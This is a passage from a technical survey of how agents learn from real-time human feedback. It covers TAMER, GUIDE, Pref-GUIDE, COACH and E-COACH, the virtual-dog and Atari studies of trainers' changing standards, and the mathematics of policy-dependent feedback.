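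An extended version, I-SABL, estimates μ⁺ and μ⁻ during training. In situations where the program has a fairly confident estimate of the right action, it can measure how often the trainer stays silent after right and wrong actions, then use those rates to interpret silence elsewhere. This works only if the trainer's habits stay the same, and people tend to give less feedback as a session goes on. If someone who usually criticises mistakes gets tired and stops, SABL would treat their silence as approval.

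### From TAMER to GUIDE

Deep TAMER (Warnell et al., 2018) replaced TAMER's simple feedback model with a neural network so that people could train agents that learn from screen images. It still chose the action with the highest predicted feedback. Zhang, Ji and colleagues point out in *GUIDE* (2024) that most studies of real-time feedback had used fewer than ten people, often including the researchers themselves. For their own study, they recruited 50 people who knew nothing about the algorithm or the tasks.

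These evaluators moved a mouse over a scale to give a continuous score while the agent played, instead of pressing keys. GUIDE assumes a fixed reaction time of one or two seconds, depending on the game, and adds each score to the task reward for the corresponding step. It then trains the agent with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and a discount factor of 0.99.

Two of the three games, finding treasure in a maze and catching an opponent, had built-in protection against the agent circling to collect praise. The agent lost 1 point for every step and earned 10 for success. Feedback scores ran from −1 to +1, so even constant praise could at most cancel the step penalty. Runs also lasted at most 15 seconds. A task without a step penalty would not have this protection.

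Each of the 50 evaluators gave feedback for ten minutes. On the two maze games, the agents they trained had an average success rate well above that of the same algorithm without feedback, and up to 40 percentage points above that of an improved Deep TAMER. Agents trained by the 15 evaluators who scored highest on tests of skills such as mental rotation and reaction speed did even better. In a bowling game, all the methods performed about equally well.

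While a person is giving scores, GUIDE also trains a network to predict them from the state and action. When the person leaves, the network's predictions replace their scores, and training continues for another ten minutes. Zhang and colleagues judged the network by inspecting its predictions on new runs, and the agent still received the task reward during this phase, so the results do not show how much of the later improvement came from the predicted scores.

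The network can replace a human trainer only if feedback is a function H(s, a) of just the state and the action. Zhang and colleagues assume this, though they note that people's criteria often change during training. Knox and Stone had already suspected in 2009 that trainers expect more as an agent improves. They recommended a model that could adapt to new feedback, but still wrote the trainer's response as H(s, a). Advise and SABL assume that a label indicates whether an action is optimal, and an action's optimality does not change as the agent learns.

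MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH algorithm drops this shared assumption, and *Pref-GUIDE* changes how GUIDE's predictor learns from the scores. If people raise their standards as the agent improves, a person who stays can start giving lower scores. But the scores from GUIDE's predictor, which stands in for the person, still reflect the standards of the first ten minutes, when the agent was a beginner.

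## How a trainer's feedback changes with the learner

TAMER, Advise, SABL and GUIDE all assume that feedback depends only on the quality of the action. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls such feedback policy-independent. Policy-dependent feedback also varies with what the agent usually does. An experimenter can find out which kind people give by showing them the same action after different histories.

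### The virtual dog

MacGlashan and colleagues ran this test with a virtual dog on a grid. People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, had to train the dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles. An "alright" dog avoided them but took a roundabout route, starting with a step to the left. A "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided the green tiles.

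After every step, the participant moved a slider with labels that ranged from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats. The researchers converted its position to a number from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing. The dog made three trips and followed a fixed script regardless of the feedback. One group of participants saw two bad trips first, another saw two alright trips and a third saw two good ones. All three groups then saw the dog take the alright route on the third trip. The table shows how each group scored the first step of that trip, which was always to the left.

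| Group | First two trips | Mean score | Median score | Difference from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | +9.8 | +24 | p < 0.05 |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | p < 0.01 |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 | p < 0.05 |

The p-values in the table come from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which check whether scores tend to fall on one side of zero. The three groups differed significantly (Kruskal–Wallis test, p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons, the improving group differed from both the steady and degrading groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other.

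Most people in the improving group praised a step that most people in the other two groups criticised. If feedback depended only on the action, all three groups would have given similar scores, so this result rules out policy-independent feedback for this task, at least as a description of the average trainer. Individuals varied a lot, and some people in the improving group still criticised the step.

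The results fit the advantage less well. If a dog always takes the alright route, the first step of that route is no better or worse than its usual behaviour, so the step's advantage is zero, but the steady group gave it −18.3. If feedback followed the advantage, the degrading group would have been the harshest, because it saw the dog do worse than before, but its criticism was, if anything, milder.

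People may combine a fixed standard with a bonus for improvement. The alright route was slower than the instructions asked for, which could account for a score of about −18, and the improvement of no longer trampling the green tiles could have added about 28 points. Or the steady group may have been annoyed because they had already scored the same step twice without any effect, while the degrading group may have thought a good dog's single lapse was an accident. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

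Before training began, the researchers also told participants that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task and showed them examples of each kind of behaviour. Participants' scores may therefore reflect this description as much as the two trips they watched. Either way, the scores depended on what people believed about the dog's policy, but a trainer who has to work out an agent's policy without help might respond differently.

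### Ratings after a better or worse agent

Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, found a similar effect with recordings of agents playing three Atari games. Participants watched a weak, moderate or strong agent play a whole game, rated it from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), then rated a recording of a moderate agent. The videos did not show the score. The researchers compared these second ratings with those from a control group that rated a moderate agent first.

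In Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout, people rated the moderate agent higher if they had just seen a weak one and lower if they had just seen a strong one. The dog experiment did not clearly show this kind of negative response to a decline. However, the game ratings were compared with first impressions, while the dog experiment compared a decline with unchanged behaviour.

Ramesh and colleagues attribute their result to contrast effects, in which people judge something against what they have just seen. Earlier studies had found these effects in the judging of Olympic gymnastics and the marking of student essays. The same bias could have produced the dog results even if nobody meant to reward improvement. A learning algorithm should use deliberate rewards for improvement, because they show the agent how to change its behavior, but it should correct for perceptual bias.

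An objective measure of performance may weaken the bias. When the researchers showed the score in Pong, people still rated the moderate agent higher after seeing a weak one, but the drop in ratings after seeing a strong one was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.069). In a preliminary test, the first recording made no detectable difference when the second came from an agent that had completed 80 per cent of its training.

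Ramesh and colleagues then simulated trainers who marked an agent down based on its past performance. The agents learned with an actor-critic method, which adjusts a policy using estimates of how good the agent's situations are. The biased feedback reduced their performance by up to 98 per cent in Atari games, though real trainers may apply such a bias less consistently.

### Praise that fades

Reports that trainers reduce their feedback over time go back to Cobot, a program that learned from users of an online community. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes five months of training in which 254 users gave the program 3,171 rewards and punishments. According to Ramesh and colleagues, the developers saw rewards fall exponentially as Cobot's performance improved.

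Feedback based on the advantage would fade as the agent improves, because an agent that always takes the best action can no longer do better than usual. But people also get tired or bored during a long session, and their feedback would fade even if the agent learned nothing.

*How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. One version of the agent began choosing moves it predicted were worse whenever its trainer's feedback became less frequent. Trainers of this version gave more feedback overall. Fatigue alone would not explain the increase, because trainers who had gone quiet could still respond when they saw a reason to. Boredom remains a possible explanation, since mistakes make a game more interesting to watch. The extra feedback had no clear effect on how well the agents learned to play.

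In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) required participants to set a feedback slider after every step a virtual dog took. The dog had to follow a path to a house without entering the garden, and it improved on a fixed schedule over several "days", regardless of the feedback. From the third day to the eighth, the 37 participants gave less and less praise for correct steps, but the average stayed positive.

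This might have been because the dog had behaved perfectly for only two days. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) therefore ran a longer version with 41 people, in which the dog was perfect for seven consecutive days. On a scale from −1 to +1, praise for correct steps along the path fell by about 0.05 a day, and was still 0.43 on the following day. A correct step has zero advantage for a perfect dog, so the advantage again predicts the direction of the change but not the level. Fatigue may also have contributed to the fall, because a tired participant could move the slider less far.

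In the 37-person experiment, participants' daily ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with the ability the researchers had programmed. Participants were worse at judging how much the dog had improved since the day before. The average correlation for those judgments was 0.44 in the 2019 analysis, though the 2015 paper had reported 0.85 for the same experiment. If the lower figure is right, people can judge how good a learner is more reliably than how fast it is improving.

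### Praise as a message

Ho and colleagues ran these experiments to find out what people expect a learner to do with praise. If people use praise as reinforcement, they expect the learner to try to get as much of it as possible, whereas if they use it as communication, they expect the learner to take it to mean that its last action was right.

To separate these, the researchers looked for the positive circuits that Knox and Stone had described, loops in which a learner could collect praise forever. In the 2015 paper, 39 people scored single steps by 24 dogs. For 36 of the 39 people, the scores added up to a positive total over a loop that went along the path and back to the start through the garden. Most participants also believed a dog would enjoy a loop like this. In the 2019 analysis, 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all.

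People would have had good reason to avoid such a loop if they meant their praise as a reward to be accumulated, but no reason to add up the scores if they meant it as a comment on each step. The labels on the slider made little difference in a follow-up experiment, where 36 of 40 people produced a loop when the options were physical, such as shocks and biscuits, and 35 of 40 did so when the options were only praise and scolding.

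In three further experiments, each with 180 participants, people trained programs that learned from their feedback as they gave it. Some programs were designed to maximise praise, while others used it as evidence about which policy the person wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but people were much more successful at getting the second kind into the house. Participants did not reduce their praise for the programs that exploited it, and in one experiment they gave slightly more praise to those best able to exploit it. The same happened when the learner was a virtual child instead of a dog. Trainers therefore respond to how skilled a learner is but may not adapt to how it uses their feedback.

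Communication could also explain why trainers give less praise over time. "Good dog" is useful information for a dog that has just found the path, but a dog that has followed the path for a week learns little from it. People also interpret feedback according to what they think the teacher knows. Ho and colleagues cite work by Meyer and others in which learners took praise well and criticism badly when they thought the teacher did not know their ability, and the reverse when they thought the teacher did. Praise for an easy task from someone who knows you well can suggest that they don't expect much of you.

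The formal model of communication in these papers does not include this effect. Like Advise and SABL, it treats each signal as evidence about whether an action matches a target policy that stays the same as the learner improves. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't explain the decline in praise and suggest adding the teacher's beliefs about what the learner already knows.

The model also does not explain the feedback of 17 of the 39 participants in the 2015 paper, who praised any step onto the path even if it led away from the house. They may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it which way to go. A trainer with this plan would later stop praising steps in the wrong direction. MacGlashan and colleagues note that behaviour analysts teach trainers to reward a flawed action while it is an improvement and punish it afterwards.

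### Why no fixed score fits

Suppose an agent has three actions in some state, with Q-values of 0, 5 and 10, and the trainer's feedback equals the advantage. V is 0 for a poor agent that always takes the worst action and 10 for a good agent that always takes the best. For simplicity, the two agents behave identically in every other state, so their Q-values are the same.

| Action | Q | Feedback to the poor agent | Feedback to the good agent | Average |
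|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Middle | 5 | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| Best | 10 | +10 | 0 | +5 |

The middle action earns +5 from a poor agent's trainer and −5 from a good agent's trainer, although its consequences are the same. No fixed reward can match both scores. A regression trained on equal numbers of each would predict zero, as if the trainer had no opinion. Similarly, pooling equal numbers of scores from the improving and steady groups in the dog experiment would give an average of about −4, which describes neither group.

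The averages in this table still rank the actions correctly because each agent received feedback on all three actions equally often, so the same amount was subtracted from every average. A real agent tries some actions mostly when it performs poorly and others mostly when it performs well, so the averages can rank them wrongly.

An agent might predict the average score it has received for each action and take the action with the highest prediction, roughly as TAMER does. While it still performs poorly, it tries the middle action once and gets +5, then tries the best action once and gets +10. It adopts the best action, and the trainer then scores that action 0 because the agent now always takes it. After two such scores, the best action's average is about 3.3, below the middle action's 5, so the agent goes back to the middle action. The trainer now gives −5, which lowers the middle action's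 average to 0, and the agent returns to the best action. If the trainer had praised the middle action more often early on, the agent would have to go back to it more times to cancel out that praise.

A score of zero is especially hard to interpret here. The trainer gives it when the agent does what it usually does, which is the worst action if the agent is poor and the best action if the agent is good.

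### Old praise and mild praise

Many learning programs store past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. This works for DAgger's labels because the right way to steer in a given state does not change as the learner improves, but stored praise can go out of date. In the three-action example, a score of +5 for the middle action was accurate when the trainer gave it, but once the agent is good, every replay of that score pushes it towards a worse action.

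Deleting old scores removes outdated praise but also loses useful information. A good agent's recent record contains many scores near zero for its usual actions and hardly any for actions it has stopped taking, so a program trained only on recent feedback would have little evidence against the worst action. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, examines when theoretical guarantees still hold if replay buffers are used with rewards that change during training. The survey describes the relationship between reward adaptation speed and learner stability as unresolved.

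Fading praise can cause problems even if the program never replays old data. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, running TAMER. The robot was meant to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first showed it the ball alone and rewarded it for staying still by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession. The trainer then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder alone. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward.

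The rapid presses had added up to a large score, so TAMER had learned to expect a lot of praise for staying still. A single press was much less than it expected, so its prediction fell. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose it predicted 10 for staying and 6 for moving forward, and each new score moved the prediction halfway towards it. After a reward of +1, the prediction for staying becomes

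10 + 0.5 × (1 − 10) = 5.5

which is lower than the 6 for moving forward. A punishment of −1 would have lowered it to 4.5, so the mild praise did almost as much harm as criticism. The trainer would have done better to give no feedback, because TAMER does not update its predictions when the trainer is silent. Under COACH, by contrast, any praise makes the action more likely.

The researchers constructed this scenario to expose the problem, so it does not show how often the problem would arise in ordinary training. But the robot would unlearn the behaviour whatever the trainer's reason for giving less praise, such as thinking it has learned the task or being tired of pressing the button.

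### Comparing moments five seconds apart

At any moment, a trainer who follows the advantage subtracts the same V from the value of every action in a state. A program can therefore avoid much of the problem by comparing scores given around the same time instead of learning their absolute values. *Pref-GUIDE* does this with the scores that 50 people gave in the GUIDE study.

Each score in the data applies to a short clip of three consecutive images and the agent's actions. *Pref-GUIDE* compares every pair of clips within a window of ten consecutive clips, or about five seconds of play, which gives 45 comparisons. The clip with the higher score counts as preferred. If the scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the full range, the pair counts as a tie. The window then moves along by one clip. This procedure turns ten minutes of feedback, or about 1,200 scores, into more than 10,000 different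 pairs.

A neural network r then learns to give each clip a reward that explains these preferences. The probability that clip A beats clip B is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose a person gives two clips scores of 0.6 and 0.2 early in training. Later, with higher standards, the same person gives two similar clips 0.1 and −0.3. A regression must fit four different scores, but *Pref-GUIDE* records the same preference both times.

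The cancellation is only approximate, because the two clips in a pair usually start from different situations. In an advantage-based score, the trainer subtracts V for the current situation, so a good recovery from a bad position could score higher than a slightly careless move from a good one, even though the careless move leaves the agent better off.

The researchers kept GUIDE's three games and two phases, and changed only the learned reward that replaces the person's feedback in the second phase. That phase lasted 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the two maze games. With feedback from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, the method did better than GUIDE's regression in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure, where the agent searches a maze. Short windows can correct for changing standards, but they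 don't help if the person's scores were unreliable from the start.

A version called *Pref-GUIDE* Voting combines evaluators' judgements to compensate for unreliable ones. It trains a separate reward network for each of the 50 people, has all the networks vote on every pair of clips, and trains a final network to predict each clip's share of the votes. This version performed best with both groups of evaluators, and in both maze games its agents did better than agents trained with a detailed reward that experts wrote. Most of that advantage probably comes from averaging out individual errors, so it is weaker evidence about changing standards than the comparison between a single person's windows and GUIDE.

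*Pref-GUIDE* attributes the inconsistency in the scores to people's changing expectations. Its main evidence is a set of plots that use an image-recognition network to place similar clips close together, with each point coloured by the score the person gave. If people scored similar behaviour similarly, neighbouring points would have similar colours, but in the maze games there was no clear pattern for most evaluators. The mismatch was less obvious in Bowling. The researchers also picked out pairs of neighbouring clips from at least 100 time steps apart and found that nearly identical behaviour had received very different scores.

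These plots show inconsistency but not its cause. Random errors or lapses of attention would also give similar clips different colours, as would a reaction to something outside the three images, such as how long the agent had been searching. The colours show the scores but not when the person gave them. To show drift, scores for similar clips would have to differ more the further apart in time they were. If the person's standards were rising, the later score would also usually be lower. The selected pairs were all far apart in time, so there are no close pairs to compare them with.

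Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers removed the five-second window and compared clips from the whole session. The agents performed noticeably worse. Purely random errors should affect nearby and distant pairs equally, so this result suggests that something changed slowly during training. It could have been the person's standards or fatigue. It could also have been the agent's situation, since clips within five seconds of each other usually show the same part of the maze.

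Researchers could separate these possibilities by inserting the same recorded clip early and late in a session, with an agent that improves for one group of trainers but not for another. If the late score fell only in the group whose agent improved, the agent's progress would be the cause, whereas an equal fall in both groups would make fatigue more likely.

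## Treating feedback as a judgement relative to current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for trainers who judge each action against what the agent usually does. It adjusts the policy directly, treating praise as a reason to take the action more often and criticism as a reason to take it less often. Because COACH doesn't learn a fixed score for each action, a trainer's old and new scores for the same action don't have to agree.

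### A person in place of the critic

An actor-critic algorithm has two parts. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value of each state and, after every step, calculates how much better or worse the step went than it had estimated:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward and s′ is the next state. If V is accurate, δ on average equals the advantage of the action. COACH has no critic and uses the person's feedback in place of δ.

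The justification comes from the policy gradient theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Let θ be the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and let ∇ be the direction in which a quantity increases fastest as θ changes. The theorem gives this direction for the expected return J:

∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)

In this formula d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, with a visit at step t counted as γᵗ of a visit. The agent can try only one action at a time, but since ∇π = π ∇log π, the inner sum is an average over the actions that the policy takes:

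Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)

So if the feedback f equals Q, the update

θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(a | s)

moves the policy in the right direction on average, where α is the size of the step. Subtracting a number v(s) from the feedback makes no difference to the average, as long as it is the same for every action in the state:

Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) v(s) = v(s) ∇Σₐ π(a | s) = v(s) ∇1 = 0

Choosing v = V turns Q into the advantage.

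For example, say the six-square robot can only go up (Q = 8) or take the detour to the left (Q = 6) from its starting square. A softmax policy stores a preference for each action and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(preference). The gradient of log π(a) is 1 − π(a) with respect to the chosen action's preference and −π(b) with respect to the preference for the other action, b. The two preferences start equal, so each action has probability 0.5, V is 7, and the advantages are +1 for up and −1 for left. With α = 0.1, a score of +1 for going up raises the preference for up by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and lowers the preference for left by the same amount.

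| Robot's action | Advantage as feedback | New chance of going up | Q as feedback | New chance of going up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | +1 | 52.5% | +8 | 69.0% |
| Left | −1 | 52.5% | +6 | 35.4% |

When the feedback is Q, the gap between the preferences moves 0.8 in favour of up or 0.6 in favour of left, with equal probability. The average change is 0.1 in favour of up, the same as with the advantage. A trainer who praises everything can therefore still teach the robot if better actions get more praise, but a few detours in a row would set it back.

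By the same argument, a trainer who gives +1 for right moves and ignores wrong ones produces the same average update as one who ignores right moves and gives −1 for wrong ones, because their scores differ by 1 for every action. Likewise, the praise people kept giving a perfect virtual dog would do no harm on average if it added the same amount to the score of every action in a given state.

### Feedback that changes as the agent learns

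With two actions, the advantage of going up is

A(up) = (1 − p)(Q(up) − Q(left))

where p is the probability of going up. As the robot adopts the better action, praise for it falls from +1 at p = 0.5 to +0.2 at p = 0.9 and +0.02 at p = 0.99. Feedback also grows with the size of the improvement. If going left led into the stairwell (Q = −10), going up at p = 0.5 would earn +9 instead of +1. The sign of the feedback can change too, as happens with the detour when the half-trained robot improves.

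MacGlashan and colleagues argue that all three patterns are useful. Tapering praise lets the trainer gradually stop giving feedback without a separate testing phase, strong feedback marks the most urgent changes, and temporary praise gives the agent a direction even when its behaviour is far from the target. Bahrpeyma extends the idea to programmed bonuses that depend on what a learner can already do, including many that reward curiosity. These are also closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

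### Delay, traces and button presses

A robot may take several actions before its trainer can press a button. Real-time COACH therefore applies feedback to the action taken d steps earlier, and shares it with the actions before that through an eligibility trace, e:

e ← λe + ∇log π(aₜ₋d | sₜ₋d)

θ ← θ + α f e

The trace is a running total of the changes that would make recent actions more likely. The decay rate λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older actions fade from it. The feedback f is the sum of the trainer's button presses when several come in quick succession, and it is zero when the trainer presses nothing, in which case the policy does not change.

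The program can keep several traces and let the trainer choose between them. MacGlashan and colleagues did this on a TurtleBot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, with the delay d set to six steps, or 0.2 seconds. The +1 and −1 buttons used λ = 0.95, so an action one second before the latest one got about a fifth as much credit. A +4 button used λ = 0.9999, so an action two minutes earlier got about 70 per cent as much. The trainer could use the +1 and −1 buttons to comment on the latest movement and the +4 button to reward a whole performance.

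### Three algorithms in a cliff world

MacGlashan and colleagues first tested COACH with simulated feedback on a grid eight squares wide and five high. The agent starts in one corner and must reach the other end of the same edge. It loses 1 point on each of the six squares in between, and the route around them takes nine moves.

They compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action under the best behaviour. Each algorithm received three kinds of feedback:

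- **Task feedback** was +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a costly square and 0 otherwise.
- **Action feedback** added +1 for every move that matched an optimal policy.
- **Improvement feedback** was the exact advantage of each move under the agent's current policy, calculated from the task rewards.

They ran each of the nine combinations 99 times and stopped any episode that lasted 1,000 steps.

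| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned the task | Could fail to learn | Did poorly with λ = 0 |
| Action | Did poorly | Did slightly better than COACH | Did well |
| Improvement | Struggled for most of training; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; the median run was comparable to COACH after about 10 episodes, but 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

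Q-learning failed under action feedback because positive circuits let it collect more praise by not finishing. COACH without a trace failed under task feedback because the +5 at the goal affected only the last move. With λ = 0.9 it learned to behave reasonably, though more slowly than Q-learning. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that COACH is robust to different feedback strategies, but they did not report any one value of λ that worked for all three. A long trace might cause trouble under action feedback because it credits each move with the praise that follows, which can reward circling.

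The improvement results show that COACH works well with the feedback it was designed for, but they do not show that people give such feedback. The scores came from a program that knew the agent's exact policy and responded to every move. The 29 per cent failure rate may not apply to the original TAMER, because the simplified version tested added a fifth of each score to a running total, whereas the original moves a prediction towards the score.

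Some of the failures may have come from the feedback itself. If an agent's policy never reaches the goal, a single good move hardly changes the outcome, because the agent then returns to its usual behaviour. Most advantages are therefore close to zero, so an agent wandering in a corner learns almost nothing. A human trainer would probably still encourage a step in the right direction.

### Five behaviours on a robot

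On the TurtleBot, the trainer used COACH to teach five behaviours, each in under two minutes including the time taken to check that it worked:

- **Push–pull:** approach a pink ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- **Hide:** back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far.
- **Ball following:** drive to the ball.
- **Alternate:** drive back and forth between the ball and a cylinder.
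- **Cylinder navigation:** drive to the cylinder.

The trainer taught the last two behaviours in stages. For alternate, the robot learned to approach the ball and turn away from it, then learned the same for the cylinder. With both objects present, it went from one to the other. For cylinder navigation, the trainer used an animal-training technique called luring. Once the robot had learned to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a single +4 for the whole journey. The robot then drove to the cylinder without the ball.

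TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two. As it learned what to do at the cylinder, mild praise caused it to unlearn part of what it had learned about the ball, and it drifted off course. It failed with the lure because it spreads feedback over less than a second of behaviour, so it could not credit the whole journey, whatever the trainer meant by the reward. The lure result therefore shows the value of long traces but gives little evidence about policy-dependent feedback.

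The trainer was a co-author of the paper and deliberately used the strategies that COACH was built for. The robot also received hand-designed image features for the colours of the two objects, and used a variant of the update that changes action preferences directly instead of following the policy gradient. The demonstration shows that COACH can work at the speed of a real robot, but not that an ordinary owner could get the same results.

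### What the trainer has to know

The "convergent" in COACH's name refers to a local optimum, a policy that no small change to the parameters would improve. A much better policy may exist elsewhere. The guarantee also requires the trainer's feedback to equal, on average, Q^π or Q^π minus a term that is the same for every action. To give such feedback, the trainer would need to know what the agent will do after each action and how well that will turn out. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that people can only estimate the policy by watching, and suggest studying how those estimates differ from the real policy. RECAP avoids this requirement by calculating advantages with a learned value function.

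Some mistakes by the trainer are harmless. If a trainer hasn't noticed that the robot has improved on the starting square, they subtract an outdated V, but the error is the same for every action there, so it cancels out. But a mistake about Q does not cancel out. If the trainer wrongly thinks the robot gets lost on the left-hand squares, they will score the detour too low, and the robot may learn to avoid a route that works.

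Outdated expectations do matter when the trainer can give only +1 or −1. While the agent whose three actions have Q-values of 0, 5 and 10 always takes the worst action, the trainer gives +1 for both of the others, which does not show which is better. Once the agent's average rises above 5, the trainer has to start giving −1 for the middle action. Otherwise, the agent could settle on that action and keep getting praise for it.

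### The missing discount

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) identifies another gap between COACH and the policy gradient theorem. The theorem weights a visit at step t by γᵗ, but COACH gives every visit the same weight. With γ = 0.9, an update at step 10 should be about a third as large as one at step 0.

In an example from Shah and colleagues, the agent starts in the middle of five states. Going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. With a discount factor γ, left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so right is better if γ is below 0.6. They point out that COACH ignores γ when the trainer's feedback is the reward for each step, so it goes left whatever γ is and can settle on a suboptimal policy.

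Setting λ equal to γ fixes this particular example, because the trace then discounts the second reward by the right amount and the agent makes only one decision that matters. But Shah and colleagues explain that λ cannot correct the weight given to states visited later in a run.

That remaining error can be serious even when the trainer gives exact advantages. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) prove that an update without the γᵗ need not be the gradient of any function. One of their examples uses γ = 0 and a single parameter that sets the probability p of choosing the first of two actions in every state. The first action is better by 2 points in the first state and worse by 4 in the second. With γ = 0 only the first decision should count, so the correct update raises p. Without the γᵗ weighting, the two states count equally and p falls to zero. The resulting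 policy is the worst possible both under the discounted objective and by total reward, which is −99 compared with +99 for always choosing the first action.

Nota and Thomas do not discuss COACH, but COACH with λ = 0 and exact advantages would make the same update. Shah and colleagues accept the original argument that COACH should converge with advantage feedback, but this example shows that the argument fails without the γᵗ weighting. The harm arises because both states share a parameter. If every state had its own parameters, omitting γᵗ would change how fast each state's policy improved but not the direction. Neural networks share parameters across all states, so omitting γᵗ can also change the direction.

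Shah and colleagues propose a variant, E-COACH (Episodic COACH), which multiplies each update by γᵗ, sets λ to 1 and resets the trace at the start of each episode. They give convergence proofs for three kinds of feedback:

- **Reward feedback** is the task's reward for the latest step. On average, E-COACH then makes the same updates as REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, which converges to a local optimum or a saddle point (a point where the gradient is zero but some changes would still help).
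- **Advantage feedback** leads to the same result. The trace also credits an action with the scores of later actions, but those advantages average zero under the current policy and so cancel out.
- **Policy feedback** is 1 if the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 otherwise. The proof treats these scores as rewards and argues that the target policy collects the most.

The last proof is weaker than the others. It assumes that E-COACH nearly reaches a globally optimal policy for the substitute rewards, although the earlier result guarantees only a local optimum or a saddle point. It also assumes that an agent following the target policy receives 1 forever. On the six squares, however, the run ends at the dock, so with a high discount factor these scores create a positive circuit and would teach the robot never to dock.

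The γᵗ factor also makes E-COACH impractical for long sessions without restarts. On a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds, with γ = 0.99, feedback given one minute into a session would have about one hundred-millionth of the effect of feedback given at the start.

Shah and colleagues tested E-COACH with simulated feedback on a 10-by-10 grid, running each algorithm ten times for 150 episodes. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER did badly with rewards and had difficulty with advantages. Q-learning did well with advantages here but had difficulty in the cliff world, so the earlier failures may depend on the task or the settings. They did not include the original COACH, so the comparison does not show how much the missing discount harms performance in practice.

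### Deep COACH and stored feedback

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extend COACH to neural networks whose only input is screen images. Their algorithm, Deep COACH, first trains part of the network to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images from Minecraft. It then freezes that part and uses human feedback to train only the small layers that choose actions.

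To get more from each piece of feedback, Deep COACH stores it with up to ten of the steps that led to it, and trains repeatedly on random samples from this store. Old feedback came from judgements of an older policy, so reusing it seems to conflict with the idea behind COACH. Arumugam and colleagues correct for part of the difference by multiplying the update for each stored action by

π_now(a | s)/π_then(a | s)

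If an action's probability has fallen from 40 to 4 per cent, its stored feedback counts a tenth as much.

In principle, this ratio can correct for more than it appears to. Suppose an old score was Q(s, a) − V_then(s), and the action's consequences have not changed since. Averaged over the actions that the old policy took, the corrected update is

Σₐ π_then · (π_now/π_then) · ∇log π_now · (Q − V_then) = Σₐ ∇π_now · Q

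V_then cancels because it is the same for every action. Replaying old praise for the middle action still pushes the agent towards that action, but replaying the stronger praise for the best action outweighs it.

Deep COACH does not meet the conditions for this cancellation. It always takes the most probable action, while the formula requires actions sampled from π_then. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that trainers could not make sense of an agent that acted at random. The trainer's signals are also limited to +1 and −1, so the store may contain equal praise for a mediocre action and a good one. If the trainer would now criticise the mediocre action, the ratio can shrink the old praise but not turn it into criticism. The ratio also does not correct for changes in the agent's later actions, which alter Q, or in the states it visits.

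Large stores of old data cause problems even without policy-dependent feedback. *On the Convergence of Experience Replay in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that a larger store gives an algorithm more data to reuse but increases the bias from outdated policies. Deep COACH's store had no size limit.

Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep COACH on two tasks in a Minecraft room. In one, the agent had to walk to a gold block, and in the other it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. The original COACH, using a linear policy on the same compressed images, failed to learn either task reliably. Deep TAMER learned to reach the block but often stopped while circling the room.

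Late in the patrol task, the Deep COACH agent sometimes cut across the middle of the room after training on a few stored examples. It usually recovered after a few more updates, whereas in some trials Deep TAMER never recovered from similar lapses. Arumugam and colleagues attribute the lapses to forgetting, which is common when neural networks learn new things. Outdated feedback could also cause such lapses, but they did not test for this by, for example, comparing old and recent stored feedback.

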